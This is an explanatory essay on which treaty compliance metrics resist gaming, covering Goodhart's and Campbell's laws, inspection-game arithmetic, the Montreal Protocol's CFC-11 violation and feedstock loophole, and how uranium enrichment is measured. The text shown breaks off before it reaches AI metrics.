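# Which treaty metrics resisted gaming, and whether AI metrics can

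## What a treaty metric is and how one can be gamed

A treaty metric is a number used to judge whether a party to an international agreement has complied. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 counts tonnes of CFCs, the refrigerant gases that destroy ozone. Nuclear agreements cap uranium enrichment, and banking supervisors compare a bank's capital with its loans. States are now considering agreements on artificial intelligence, which would also need metrics, such as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the political feasibility of such agreements can depend on verifiability, meaning how well each state can determine whether the others comply.

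A party games a metric when it improves or preserves its number without doing what the number is meant to measure. Some treaty metrics have resisted this well, but parties have gamed others for years.

In an invented example, two countries share a lake, and factories on both shores use a toxic solvent, some of which ends up in the water. The countries agree that neither will use more than 100 tonnes a year. The regulated quantity is what the agreement limits, here solvent use. The metric is the figure, in tonnes, used each year to judge whether a country kept its promise. The outcome is what the agreement exists to prevent, here contamination of the lake. If the eastern government reports that its factories used 90 tonnes, that figure is a declaration, which is a party's report about itself. If inspectors from the western shore weigh the drums at the eastern factory gates, their figure is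 an independent measurement, because the eastern government does not control the scales.

The metric and the regulated quantity are different things, though easily confused, and most problems start when their values differ. For example, the eastern factories may have used 130 tonnes in a year when the metric shows 90.

### From activity to harm

Factories use solvent (the activity), some of it leaks into the lake (the release), the water becomes contaminated (the outcome), and people who drink the water fall ill (the harm). Negotiators could set the limit at any of these stages, on tonnes used, kilograms discharged, concentration in the water, or cases of illness.

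The two populations care about illness, but a rise in illness does not show which country caused it. Both countries discharge waste, the water mixes, and people fall ill for other reasons too, so a limit on illness would let each government blame the other. Tonnes measured at the factory gate are indisputably attributable to one country. However, they track the harm less closely, since a factory that captures all its waste counts the same as one that pours it into the lake.

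*From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of chain for a proposed method of cooling the planet with reflective particles in the stratosphere. The chain runs from the particles that operators inject, through the sunlight those particles reflect, to the response of the climate and the damage that states might claim. Quantities further down the chain matter more to policy but depend more on models. The paper proposes limiting the quantity furthest down the chain that can still be measured and attributed to the particles, which it takes to be the reflected sunlight. It credits much of the Montreal Protocol's success to a similar choice, since the protocol limits production and consumption of ozone-depleting gases instead of regulating the thickness of the ozone layer. Three of the four authors work for Stardust, a company developing the particle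 technique, so their case for measurable limits is partly a case for their own product. However, the lake example also supports their point about attribution, and it involves no geoengineering.

Attribution fades faster in some chains than in others, though. A nuclear test is already a release, but it happens at a particular place. Yahav and colleagues report that the sensor network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with more than 300 stations, detected all six North Korean tests, even though the treaty has never entered into force. Attribution seems to depend on whether the traces of different parties mix before anyone can measure them.

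### Four ways to game a number

A party that wants a better number than its conduct deserves has four options.

1. Report falsely. States that register satellites with the United Nations under-describe their military payloads, according to Yahav and colleagues.
2. Hide the activity. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons under a convention that had no inspections, until defectors exposed the programme, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies*.
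3. Reclassify it. American police forces under pressure to show falling crime in the early 1970s recorded offences in less serious categories.
4. Meet the number while defeating its purpose. Soviet nail factories whose targets were in tonnes produced the largest nails they could.

In the lake example, the eastern country could report 90 when the true figure is 130, run an unlisted workshop in the hills, relabel some of the solvent as a cleaning agent that the agreement does not cover, or switch its factories to a different solvent that is just as toxic.

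These methods call for different defences. A false report can be caught by checking it against someone else's record, such as the exporter's figure for what the importer claims to have bought. Hidden activity is harder to catch, because a declaration can be accurate for every site it lists and still omit others. Wasil and colleagues warn against over-reliance on self-reporting, but in one of their own cases, inspecting the declared sites more closely would not have been enough. An Iranian opposition group revealed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, and international inspectors followed up. Ships that switch off their transponders to evade sanctions or fishing rules are also hiding activity. The relabelled drum and the substitute solvent need no secrecy, and the eastern factories operate openly.

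### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England in the early 1970s, when central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures that central banks had picked. In a first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls telling a conference in Sydney that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A note on the author in Friedman and Goodhart (2003), *Money, Inflation and the Constitutional Position of the Central Bank*, gives the same wording. The version that most people quote, that a measure stops being a good one once it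 becomes a target, is a later restatement by Marilyn Strathern.

Goodhart's law describes the fourth way of gaming. After the British authorities lifted their controls on bank lending in 1971, banks competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. Each redeposited loan added to the measured money supply without anyone buying anything or having to falsify the statistics. The banks wanted market share, which suggests that a metric can stop measuring what it was meant to measure even when nobody intends to game it.

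Goodhart's law rests on little evidence. Goodhart himself calls it a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, and the oil shock of 1973 would have disturbed the statistics anyway. He also notes that the authorities who set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may ignore the regulated party's manipulation of the figure. In a treaty, the body that judges compliance may have the same motive.

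Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, stated his own law at about the same time. He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it attracts "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The first effect covers false reports, hidden activity and reclassification, all of which spoil the indicator. The second covers the fourth way, where the figure may be accurate but the conduct behind it has worsened.

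One of Campbell's examples was the share of crimes that police solve. Officers could raise it by not recording complaints, and nobody else kept a record to compare. They could also raise it through bargains that made justice worse. A burglar caught in the act got a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to, probably including some he had not committed.

Campbell also compared vote counts and census figures in Chicago. Officials took elaborate precautions when counting votes and few when taking the census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right to, because votes had long decided who got jobs and money, while hardly anyone had used census figures for political decisions. If he was right, a treaty metric may have a clean record only because no one had anything to gain by manipulating it. He did not think corruption was inevitable, though. The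 American cost-of-living index seemed relatively immune even though it was in official use, and he urged researchers to find out why.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why the unmeasured side of the work suffers, which neither law does. In its model, an employer gives a worker several tasks, and the worker decides how to divide attention among them. The burden on the worker depends on the total attention given. The employer sees only imperfect signals of performance, and none for some tasks. Raising the reward for a measured task then draws attention away from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores would spend less time on curiosity and writing. Workers on piece rates turn out more goods of lower quality, or neglect the machines they share.

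The reward for one task should therefore weaken as the competing tasks become harder to measure, and in some cases the best contract is a fixed wage. In the lake example, a harsher penalty for exceeding 100 tonnes could make the water worse if it drives factories to a toxic substitute that nobody counts. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest restricting the competing activity directly instead of adjusting the reward, which for the lake would mean banning the substitute. The analogy is limited because the employer in their model designs the contract, whereas states negotiate the rules that bind them. It indicates which way effort will move under a given metric but gives little idea of how far it will move.

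### When cheating pays

Suppose a party gains G by breaking the limit and spends C on disguising the breach. Inspectors detect it with probability p, and detection brings a penalty P. For a party that looks only at expected value, cheating pays when

G > C + pP.

Suppose G = 100, C = 20 and P = 400. If the probability of detection, p, is 0.1, the expected net gain from cheating is 100 − 20 − (0.1 × 400) = 40. If p is 0.3, cheating has an expected net loss of 40. The break-even point is (G − C)/P = 80/400 = 0.2, so cheating has an expected net loss whenever p exceeds 0.2.

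If disguise costs 60 instead of 20, the break-even probability falls to 0.1, so a number this expensive to fake needs only half as much inspection. If disguise still costs 20 but the penalty is 50 instead of 400, the break-even probability would have to be 1.6, which is above 1, so even certain detection would not deter that party.

The inequality is a simple version of models that mathematicians have studied since the early 1960s, when the American arms control agency commissioned the first serious work. *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party keeps a legal obligation that it may have an interest in breaking. The inspection scheme should make compliance the better choice. According to *Timely inspection and deterrence*, inspections deter a party when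 it can expect less from illegal behaviour than from legal behaviour.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) works through a simple case, ticket inspection on Munich's public transport. Dodging the fare pays as long as the fare exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of a check, which is the inequality above with C set to zero. Munich's figures were close to break-even, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that the inspectors recovered only about half their own cost in fines. Avenhaus suggests that one reason is that habitual dodgers recognise the inspectors and slip away in time. Deterrence therefore depends on the value of p that the cheat faces, which can be well below the average rate of inspection.

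The simple formula also assumes that the cheat keeps the gain after detection, which fits a state that has already learned how to build a weapon but not a smuggler who loses the cargo. Avenhaus removes that gain in his arms control model. A violator receives d if undetected and loses b if detected, while a party that complies receives nothing. Compliance is then the better choice when the probability of escaping detection is below 1/(1 + d/b). With d = 80, the earlier gain net of disguise, and b = 400, that limit is 5/6, so inspectors need to catch more than one violation in six.

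Measurement errors complicate this, because inspectors will sometimes accuse a party that has complied, which makes compliance less attractive. If an honest party faces a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, with a loss of 50, the detection probability needed for deterrence rises from about 0.167 to 0.177. This direct effect is small, but the strategic effect is larger. In the model, steady compliance is no longer stable once false alarms are possible. An inspector who felt sure of compliance would stop checking to avoid false alarms, and an unchecked party would cheat. Avenhaus finds that compliance can be stable again if the inspector credibly announces in advance how sensitive the checks will be and always carries them out. This is a reason to write inspections into an agreement rather than leave them to someone's discretion.

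Nobody can look up G or P for a real state, and governments do not strictly maximise expected value, so the inequality is most useful for showing which term a given feature of a metric changes.

### Three criteria as questions

Measurability depends on how accurately the quantity can be measured and who controls the instrument. Suppose the limit is 100 tonnes and the scales at the factory gates can be wrong by 10 tonnes in either direction. If inspectors flag every reading above 100, they will sometimes accuse a country that used only 95. If they flag only readings above 110, they will miss some violations. A more accurate scale reduces both problems.

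Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, study the common case in which the inspected party supplies the data and can manipulate them to conceal illegal acts. Inspectors can respond with material accountancy, a check that what entered a plant equals what left it plus what remains. Without some independent check, a registry becomes unverifiable self-reporting, which is how Yahav and colleagues describe the United Nations register of space objects. Speed also matters, because even an accurate figure is no use if it arrives after the weapon is finished. *Timely inspection and deterrence* uses a "critical time", the longest inspectors can take to detect a violation if the agreement is to achieve its aim.

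A metric's manipulability depends on how hard each of the four ways of gaming it would be. A false report is harder to get away with if someone else holds a record to check it against. Hiding the activity may take a second factory, with its own power supply and a workforce that keeps quiet. Reclassification is easy where the party itself decides which category applies, and defeating the purpose is easier when the unlisted substitutes are good. A party needs only one of these methods, so the easiest one roughly determines how hard the metric is to game.

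Reclassification and substitution often break no rule. The penalty P is then zero, so pP is also zero and the condition reduces to G > C. More inspection cannot change this, so the parties have to redraw the categories or extend the list.

Scientific consensus also involves separate questions: how to measure the quantity, how it relates to the harm, and where to set the limit. Chemists might agree on how to test a drum of solvent, and biologists might agree that the solvent kills fish, while both groups disagree about whether the lake can tolerate 100 tonnes or only 60. Once a treaty is in force, disagreement over how to measure probably does the most damage. It gives an accused party a defence, and other governments will hesitate to punish a breach when their own experts cannot agree that it happened, which lowers P in the inequality.

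### Why bank capital rules belong in the comparison

The international rules on bank capital are an agreed standard, not a treaty. They require a bank's funding from its owners to be at least a set percentage of its assets, after each asset is multiplied by a risk weight. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and banking supervisors, writes the rules. Its charter gives it no supranational authority and its decisions no legal force, and it relies on its members' commitments. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* notes that national authorities nevertheless write its standards into domestic law, including in countries outside the membership.

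The Basel ratio is a useful test of a metric even without a treaty, because the incentives matter more. Authorities from many countries negotiated it, it enters domestic law almost everywhere that matters to large banks, and those banks have a financial reason to inflate it. National supervisors impose the penalty, so the inequality applies both to the bank that reports its ratio and to the supervisor, who may prefer, as Goodhart warned, to see a target met. Supervisors can also fine a bank or take away its licence. No international inspectorate has that kind of power over a state, so any gaming that succeeds against bank supervisors should worry treaty designers.

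## Ozone: why the treaty limits chemicals instead of ozone

The Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of certain chemicals, most of which served as refrigerants, foam-blowing agents or fire suppressants. It does not limit ozone loss itself, so no country breaches the treaty when the ozone layer gets thinner. The chemicals drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine and bromine, which destroy ozone. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancers and cataracts.

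The treaty has 198 parties. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves them, says 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out.

### How a country's number is calculated

The protocol defines a country's consumption as what it produces plus what it imports, minus what it exports. Gas that leaks from an old refrigerator does not count, because it already counted in the year someone made or imported it. Production excludes whatever a country destroys with an approved technology and whatever chemical plants use up as feedstock, the raw material for making other chemicals.

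Each chemical has a weight, its ozone-depletion potential, which is the damage that a tonne of it does to ozone compared with a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-11 was once common in insulating foam and has a weight of 1. Halon 1301, a fire suppressant, has a weight of 10, and HCFC-22, a refrigerant, only 0.055. For each group of chemicals the metric is

consumption = sum of [weight × (production + imports − exports)].

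Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, which has a weight of 0.055, for air conditioners, imports 200 and exports 400. It also imports 100 tonnes of HCFC-141b, a foam-blowing agent with a weight of 0.11. Its consumption is (0.055 × 800) + (0.11 × 100) = 44 + 11 = 55 weighted tonnes. Because the limit applies to the group, the country could give up the HCFC-141b and use another 200 tonnes of HCFC-22 without changing the total. If one of its plants also makes 5,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 and turns all of it into plastics, the total is still 55.

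The weights prevent a country from meeting its limit by switching to a smaller tonnage of a much more destructive chemical in the same group. Chemicals outside the list have no weight. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), a record of the July talks in Bangkok, describes Lesotho's attempt to put nitrous oxide on the agenda as the last ozone-depleting substance that the protocol does not control. Lesotho later withdrew its proposal for a scientific assessment.

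The exporting and importing governments both record each legal shipment, but that helps only if someone compares the records, and delegates in Bangkok were still discussing how to reconcile export data with import data. Only the producing country's government reports production. If it wants to understate the amount, or does not know about an illegal factory, it can report zero, and no other country will have records to check that figure against.

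### Why ozone itself would be a poor metric

Every southern spring, an ozone hole opens over Antarctica. Scientists define it as the area where ozone falls below 220 Dobson units (Kovac, 2026, *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*). A hundred Dobson units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure.

The ozone hole was among the smallest in decades in 2025, then the largest in a decade in 2026. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranks the 2025 hole the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, about 36.7 million tonnes of ozone were missing, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole covered an average of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season and was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026).

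The difference came from the polar vortex, a ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. Clouds form in that air, and their particles help chlorine and bromine destroy ozone. Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery* (2025) reports that the vortex was weaker than normal in August 2025, which kept temperatures up. In 2026 it was unusually large and strong. The chemicals cannot explain the difference, because their concentrations change slowly. Levels in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to where they were before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

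If the protocol had capped the size of the hole, every party might have complied in 2025 and broken the treaty in 2026 without changing its conduct. Compliance would also have depended on which feature of the hole the treaty measured. The 2026 hole was very wide, but NOAA found the depletion inside it less severe than in the record years of a decade or two ago. Whichever feature the treaty measured, nobody could have said whose chemicals were responsible.

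Researchers can see the treaty's effect in ozone data, but only with the help of a model. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles (about 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000. This estimate is useful for judging whether the treaty is working, but it would be weak evidence for accusing a government of violating the treaty.

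An ozone limit would probably have missed the best-known violation of the protocol, the illegal production of CFC-11 in the 2010s. Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, estimated its largest future effect on global average ozone at less than 0.1 per cent. That is too small to distinguish from changes caused by the weather, but the concentration of CFC-11 revealed the violation.

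### From air samples to emissions

Two networks measure these gases in the air, one run by NOAA and the other called the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE). Their sites include Alert in the Canadian Arctic, Mace Head in Ireland, Cape Grim in Tasmania and the South Pole. Most are remote, because air that has travelled far from any factory better reflects the global average.

The calculation resembles working out how fast a tap is running from the water level in a leaking bath. Scientists convert the concentration into a stock, the total mass of the gas in the atmosphere. They also need its lifetime, roughly how long the gas lasts before natural processes destroy it. Then

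emissions = yearly change in stock + stock ÷ lifetime.

In round numbers, the stock of CFC-11 is 5 million tonnes and its lifetime is 50 years. Natural processes remove 100,000 tonnes a year, so without emissions the stock would shrink by 2 per cent a year. If it shrinks by only 0.8 per cent, or 40,000 tonnes, emissions must be 60,000 tonnes. If the decline slows to 0.5 per cent, emissions must have risen to 75,000 tonnes. A slowdown of 0.3 percentage points therefore implies 15,000 extra tonnes of emissions a year.

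This method measures changes in emissions better than levels. If the true lifetime were 60 years, the two estimates would drop to about 43,000 and 58,000 tonnes, but the difference would still be 15,000. A more serious problem is that shifting winds in the stratosphere can change how fast the gas breaks down, which looks like a change in emissions. Scientists therefore also compare concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres. Most industry is in the north and air crosses the equator slowly, so new emissions should widen the gap.

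To identify which country emissions came from, scientists also need frequent measurements just downwind of an industrial region. When the wind carries a plume of pollution over the station, the concentration jumps. Computer models of the weather trace the air back to its source, and statistical methods find the pattern of emissions that best fits the recorded jumps. Chipperfield and colleagues note that scientists can do this for relatively few parts of the world.

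Another difficulty is that the treaty limits production, while the instruments measure what escapes into the air. CFC-11 can stay in the foam of a building or refrigerator for decades, and the amount stored in such products, called the bank, keeps leaking even if every party complies. Estimates of the CFC-11 bank in 2018 range from 900,000 to 2.3 million tonnes. A single year's emissions are therefore weak evidence of new production. A sustained rise is more suspicious, because leaks should decline as the bank empties if nobody is adding to it.

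### The CFC-11 episode

By 2010 the parties had, according to their own reports, stopped producing CFC-11 for any use the protocol limits. Its atmospheric concentration had been falling by 0.8 per cent a year since 2002, but emissions rose from 2013 and the decline slowed to about 0.5 per cent a year. Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported this in 2018. They estimated emissions of 67,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2014–2016, which was 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes more than the average for 2002–2012. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres had also widened, so the source was probably in the north.

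The announcement did not identify who was responsible. Later in 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam manufacturers in China had told its investigators they were using CFC-11. Air samples cannot show which companies use the chemical or what they use it for.

In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) then traced much of the rise in emissions to eastern China. They used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, both downwind of the Chinese mainland. Eastern China's CFC-11 emissions were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. They concluded that the likely cause was new production, which would violate the phase-out.

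Carbon tetrachloride emissions also support this conclusion, because faster leaks from old foam would not explain how they changed. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and some of it escapes. According to Chipperfield and colleagues, eastern China's emissions of the chemical rose from 6,000 ± 1,400 tonnes a year in 2011–2012 to 10,000 ± 2,000 in 2014–2017, then fell back.

Emissions returned to their earlier level in 2019. The global total fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in one year, and emissions from eastern China in 2019 were 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 average. Sunyoung Park and colleagues reported the decline in eastern China in February 2021, alongside a second paper on the global decline.

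Publicity may well have helped stop the cheating, but some of the illegal production may have ended before anyone outside the industry knew about it. Eastern China's emissions of CFC-12, which factories usually make together with CFC-11, dropped suddenly in about 2016, and its carbon tetrachloride emissions started to fall in about 2017.

Detection was slow. Scientists published the rise five years after it began, identified the region a year later, and reported that the rise had ended almost two years after that. By then the unexpected emissions totaled between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how much the old bank would have leaked anyway.

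The delay in detection did limited damage, because ozone depletion depends on the chemicals that accumulate over decades. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the episode will postpone the recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica. Each further million tonnes of emissions would have added about three years to the global delay. The treaty can therefore tolerate a monitoring network that takes five years to notice a violation, which would be far too slow to catch a state building a weapon.

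Much also remained unknown. Chipperfield and colleagues attribute 60 ± 40 per cent of the global rise to eastern China, so its share could be anywhere from a fifth to all of it. Rigby and colleagues found no significant increase in any other region with suitable data, but most of the world had no suitable data. The stations also could not measure CFC-11 still locked inside new foam. Illegal production may have added as much as 112,000 tonnes to eastern China's bank by 2019, and this will leak for years, masked by legal emissions from older products.

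### The feedstock exemption

Making CFC-11 for foam and reporting zero is a violation, because the treaty forbade the production and the report was false, whether or not the government knew it. With a loophole, a party can release the same kind of chemical while obeying every rule and reporting accurately. The protocol's largest loophole is probably production for feedstock, which parties must report but don't have to limit.

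The feedstock exemption was reasonable when the parties relied on it in the early 1990s. A plant that turns a chemical into something else destroys it, so only leaks matter. In 1994 the treaty's technical panel estimated that well-run plants lost about 0.5 per cent of their feedstock. It also expected feedstock emissions to fall, since carbon tetrachloride was mainly used to make CFC-11 and CFC-12, which were about to be phased out.

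*Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) shows that neither expectation held. Reported feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and the typical loss is now 3.6 per cent, about seven times the original figure. Two kinds of evidence support this rate. Dividing global emissions, inferred from air measurements, by reported production gives 2 to 4 per cent for most feedstocks. Adding up the estimated losses at each stage gives 3.6 per cent: 2.5 in production, 0.5 in distribution and 0.6 when the plant converts the feedstock into its final product. Carbon tetrachloride has a separate estimate of 4.3 per cent.

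In the worked example, the country that turned 5,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 into plastics had an official consumption of 55 weighted tonnes. If 0.5 per cent of the feedstock escapes, the country emits 25 tonnes, or about 1.4 weighted tonnes. At 3.6 per cent, it emits 180 tonnes, or 9.9 weighted tonnes. The metric omits these emissions, even though at the higher rate they equal almost a fifth of the country's official consumption.

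Reimann and colleagues estimate the effect on ozone by comparing possible futures. They project the production of each feedstock from its growth between 2014 and 2024 and from expected demand. For example, they project that carbon tetrachloride production will grow by 4 per cent a year until 2034 and then stay level. They multiply production by a loss rate to get emissions, convert the emissions into future concentrations, and combine all the chlorine and bromine into one measure of the threat to ozone. Recovery means that this measure returns to its 1980 value over the middle latitudes.

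With no feedstock emissions from 2024 onwards, that happens in 2065. With losses of 0.5 per cent it happens in 2066, so the original assumption would have been nearly harmless if true. At present loss rates it happens in 2073, a delay of 7 years (range 6 to 11). The CFC-11 violation delayed it by about a year. The two studies use different models, so the comparison is rough, but the legal emissions appear to be a much bigger problem.

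The estimated delay of 7 years depends heavily on industry's demand for feedstocks in the 2030s and 2040s, which nobody knows. If demand for all feedstocks kept growing until 2050 as it did in the last decade, the delay would be well above 10 years. One disputed estimate puts the loss rate for halon 1301 at 26 per cent, which would add another 4 years. Plants could shorten the delay by fixing their leaks. Part of the growth in demand comes from environmental policy, because manufacturers use carbon tetrachloride to make new refrigerants that replace hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the greenhouse gases that the parties agreed to phase down in the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

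Some ozone-depleting chemicals do not appear in the declarations. If a plant makes a CFC and consumes it in the next step of the same integrated process, without isolating it, the protocol treats it as an intermediate and requires no report. Unwanted by-products need no report either. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* (Bourguet and Lickley, 2024) tries to estimate the amount of this unreported production.

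Between 2004 and 2019, countries reported making less and less CFC-113 and CFC-114 as feedstock, but emissions of both gases, excluding leaks from old products, showed no sign of falling. Either plants were leaking a larger share of what they made, or production was higher than reported. Both chemicals are used to make HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, and CFC-115 is a by-product of making another, HFC-125. Combined output of the two refrigerants had grown from around 200,000 to 500,000 tonnes a year. Bourguet and Lickley built a statistical model of the whole production chain, with plausible ranges for each leak rate and chemical yield, and kept the combinations that reproduced the measured concentrations.

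In the model, making HFC-134a accounts for 90 per cent (82–94) of CFC-113 emissions in 2015–2019, and making HFC-125 accounts for 81 per cent (68–92) of CFC-115 emissions. Modelled production of CFC-113 as a feedstock, or raw material, grew from 83,000 tonnes in 2004 to 205,000 in 2019, while the reported total fell. The inferred leak rate of 3.4 per cent was normal for a modern plant, so production missing from the reports is a more likely explanation than worse leaks. Only high-income countries reported any CFC-113 feedstock from 2008 to 2019, but in the model 63 per cent of the production in 2015–2019 was in low- and middle-income countries, though with a range of 32 to 87 per cent.

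These estimates are uncertain because companies do not publish which chemical route each plant uses, and the production figures for the refrigerants are partly estimates. The model also uses leak rates that stay constant over time.

Even if the estimates are right, they do not establish that anyone broke the treaty. Governments must report CFC-113 that a plant isolates and uses later, which counts as feedstock, but not CFC-113 that a plant pipes straight into the next reaction, which counts as an intermediate. The emissions look identical from a monitoring station, so an inspector would have to see the plant to tell which process it uses.

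Experts agree that chlorine and bromine destroy ozone and on how to measure the gases, which are the points the treaty most depends on. The parties have written the weights into the treaty, so a country cannot dispute them when its number is too high. Experts agree much less about leaks. International guidance for greenhouse gas inventories suggests a rate of 4 per cent for the production of fluorinated gases, with a range from 0.1 to 20 per cent. The 0.5 per cent figure did harm partly because it was uncontroversial. It described well-run plants, and the parties left the exemption in place while the industry changed.

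To close the loophole, the parties would have to limit feedstock emissions, narrow the exemption or require reports on intermediates and by-products. Since 1990, they have urged one another to minimise these emissions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that the group negotiating on feedstock could not agree at the parties' November 2025 meeting, and the parties postponed the decision.

### Unexplained emissions and the decisions of 2026

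Every four years, scientists assess the state of the ozone layer for the parties. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) listed unexplained emissions of several CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that some factories once earned carbon credits for destroying. It could not establish whether all the unexpected CFC-11 emissions had ended, because the gaps in monitoring were too large. The executive summary of the 2026 assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

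At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties discussed the gaps. Measured levels of HFC-23 in the atmosphere still do not match the emissions countries report. The parties adopted a decision that encourages, but does not require, countries to share emissions data derived from air measurements, and asks the scientific panel for more analysis. They could not agree on stronger licensing and data reporting, which might have made illegal trade harder to hide, and postponed the subject until 2027.

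They also failed to decide on new monitoring stations. Advisers had identified ten possible sites in southern Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and South America. Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam had expressed interest in hosting a station. The protocol's fund for developing countries had opened a budget line for pilot projects, and the European Union was trying to raise 4.5 million euros for at least three stations. The talks in Kigali stalled over both funding and the operating arrangements for host countries.

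Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that, according to WMO, the network of ground stations that tracks ozone itself is shrinking. Losing these stations would make it harder to tell whether the treaty is achieving its purpose. It would not directly help a country hide CFC production, because the stations' ozone instruments measure ozone, not CFCs. But some sites monitor the chemicals too, including the South Pole, where NOAA also launches balloons to measure ozone.

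The stations most able to catch a violator are those near industry, and a country must agree to host them. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Saudi Arabia and India stressed in the July talks that hosting was voluntary and that the stations must not become a means of enforcement. Iran asked whether neighbouring countries within a station's range would also have to consent. Rigby and colleagues could trace CFC-11 to eastern China without China's consent because stations in South Korea and Japan happened to be downwind. If neighbours had a veto, a country in China's position could block the stations that would detect its emissions.

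## Uranium enrichment levels and the inspectors who measure them

Unlike CFCs, which escape into the air, uranium in a steel cylinder is almost impossible to measure from a neighbouring country. Inspectors have to weigh the cylinder and take a sample, which they can do only if the state that owns it lets them in.

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material. The treaty does not limit how far a state may enrich uranium, as long as the purpose is peaceful and the state declares the material. Numerical caps come from separate agreements, such as the one Iran made with six powers in 2015.

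### What enrichment measures

Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235. These are isotopes, forms of the same element with different masses, and only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment means both the percentage of uranium-235 and the process of raising it. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, while weapon designers prefer about 93 per cent. The IAEA classes uranium at 20 per cent or above as high-enriched.

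The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so plants separate them by mass. They convert the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in centrifuges at 50,000 revolutions per minute or more. The heavier molecules drift outwards, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so plants connect hundreds or thousands of them in chains called cascades.

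Laboratories measure enrichment with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass. They calibrate it with reference materials whose composition an authoritative body has certified. Two competent laboratories testing parts of the same sample should therefore report the same enrichment, within a small, known error, whichever government employs them.

The ratio is also hard to manipulate. Converting the gas to metal or powder does not change it, and neither does relabeling the material. To lower it, an owner has to mix in uranium of lower enrichment, which serves the limit's purpose by making the material less useful for a bomb.

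### Why the percentage is not enough

The first few percentage points of enrichment account for most of the uranium-238 that must be removed to make material for a bomb. *The Uranium Enrichment Process* (Katz, 2023) illustrates this with 993 atoms of uranium-238 and 7 of uranium-235. Removing 860 of the uranium-238 atoms raises enrichment to 5 per cent. Removing another 105 raises it to 20 per cent, 23 more bring it to about 58 per cent, and a final four bring it to about 88 per cent.

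Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units (SWU). The physicist John Holdren calculates in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026) that it takes 202 SWU to turn natural uranium into one kilogram at 93 per cent. By the time the uranium reaches 5 per cent enrichment, 71 per cent of that work is done. The same formula puts the share at about 90 per cent for 20 per cent enrichment. For 60 per cent enrichment, Holdren puts it at 97 per cent, and Robert Goldston of Princeton, quoted in the Associated Press' *What we know about Iran's uranium stockpile* (2026), puts it at 99 per cent.

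The last stages of enrichment take less effort because they process only a small fraction of the original material. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, a tonne of natural uranium yields 120 to 130 kilograms of power reactor fuel but only 5.6 kilograms of weapons-grade material.

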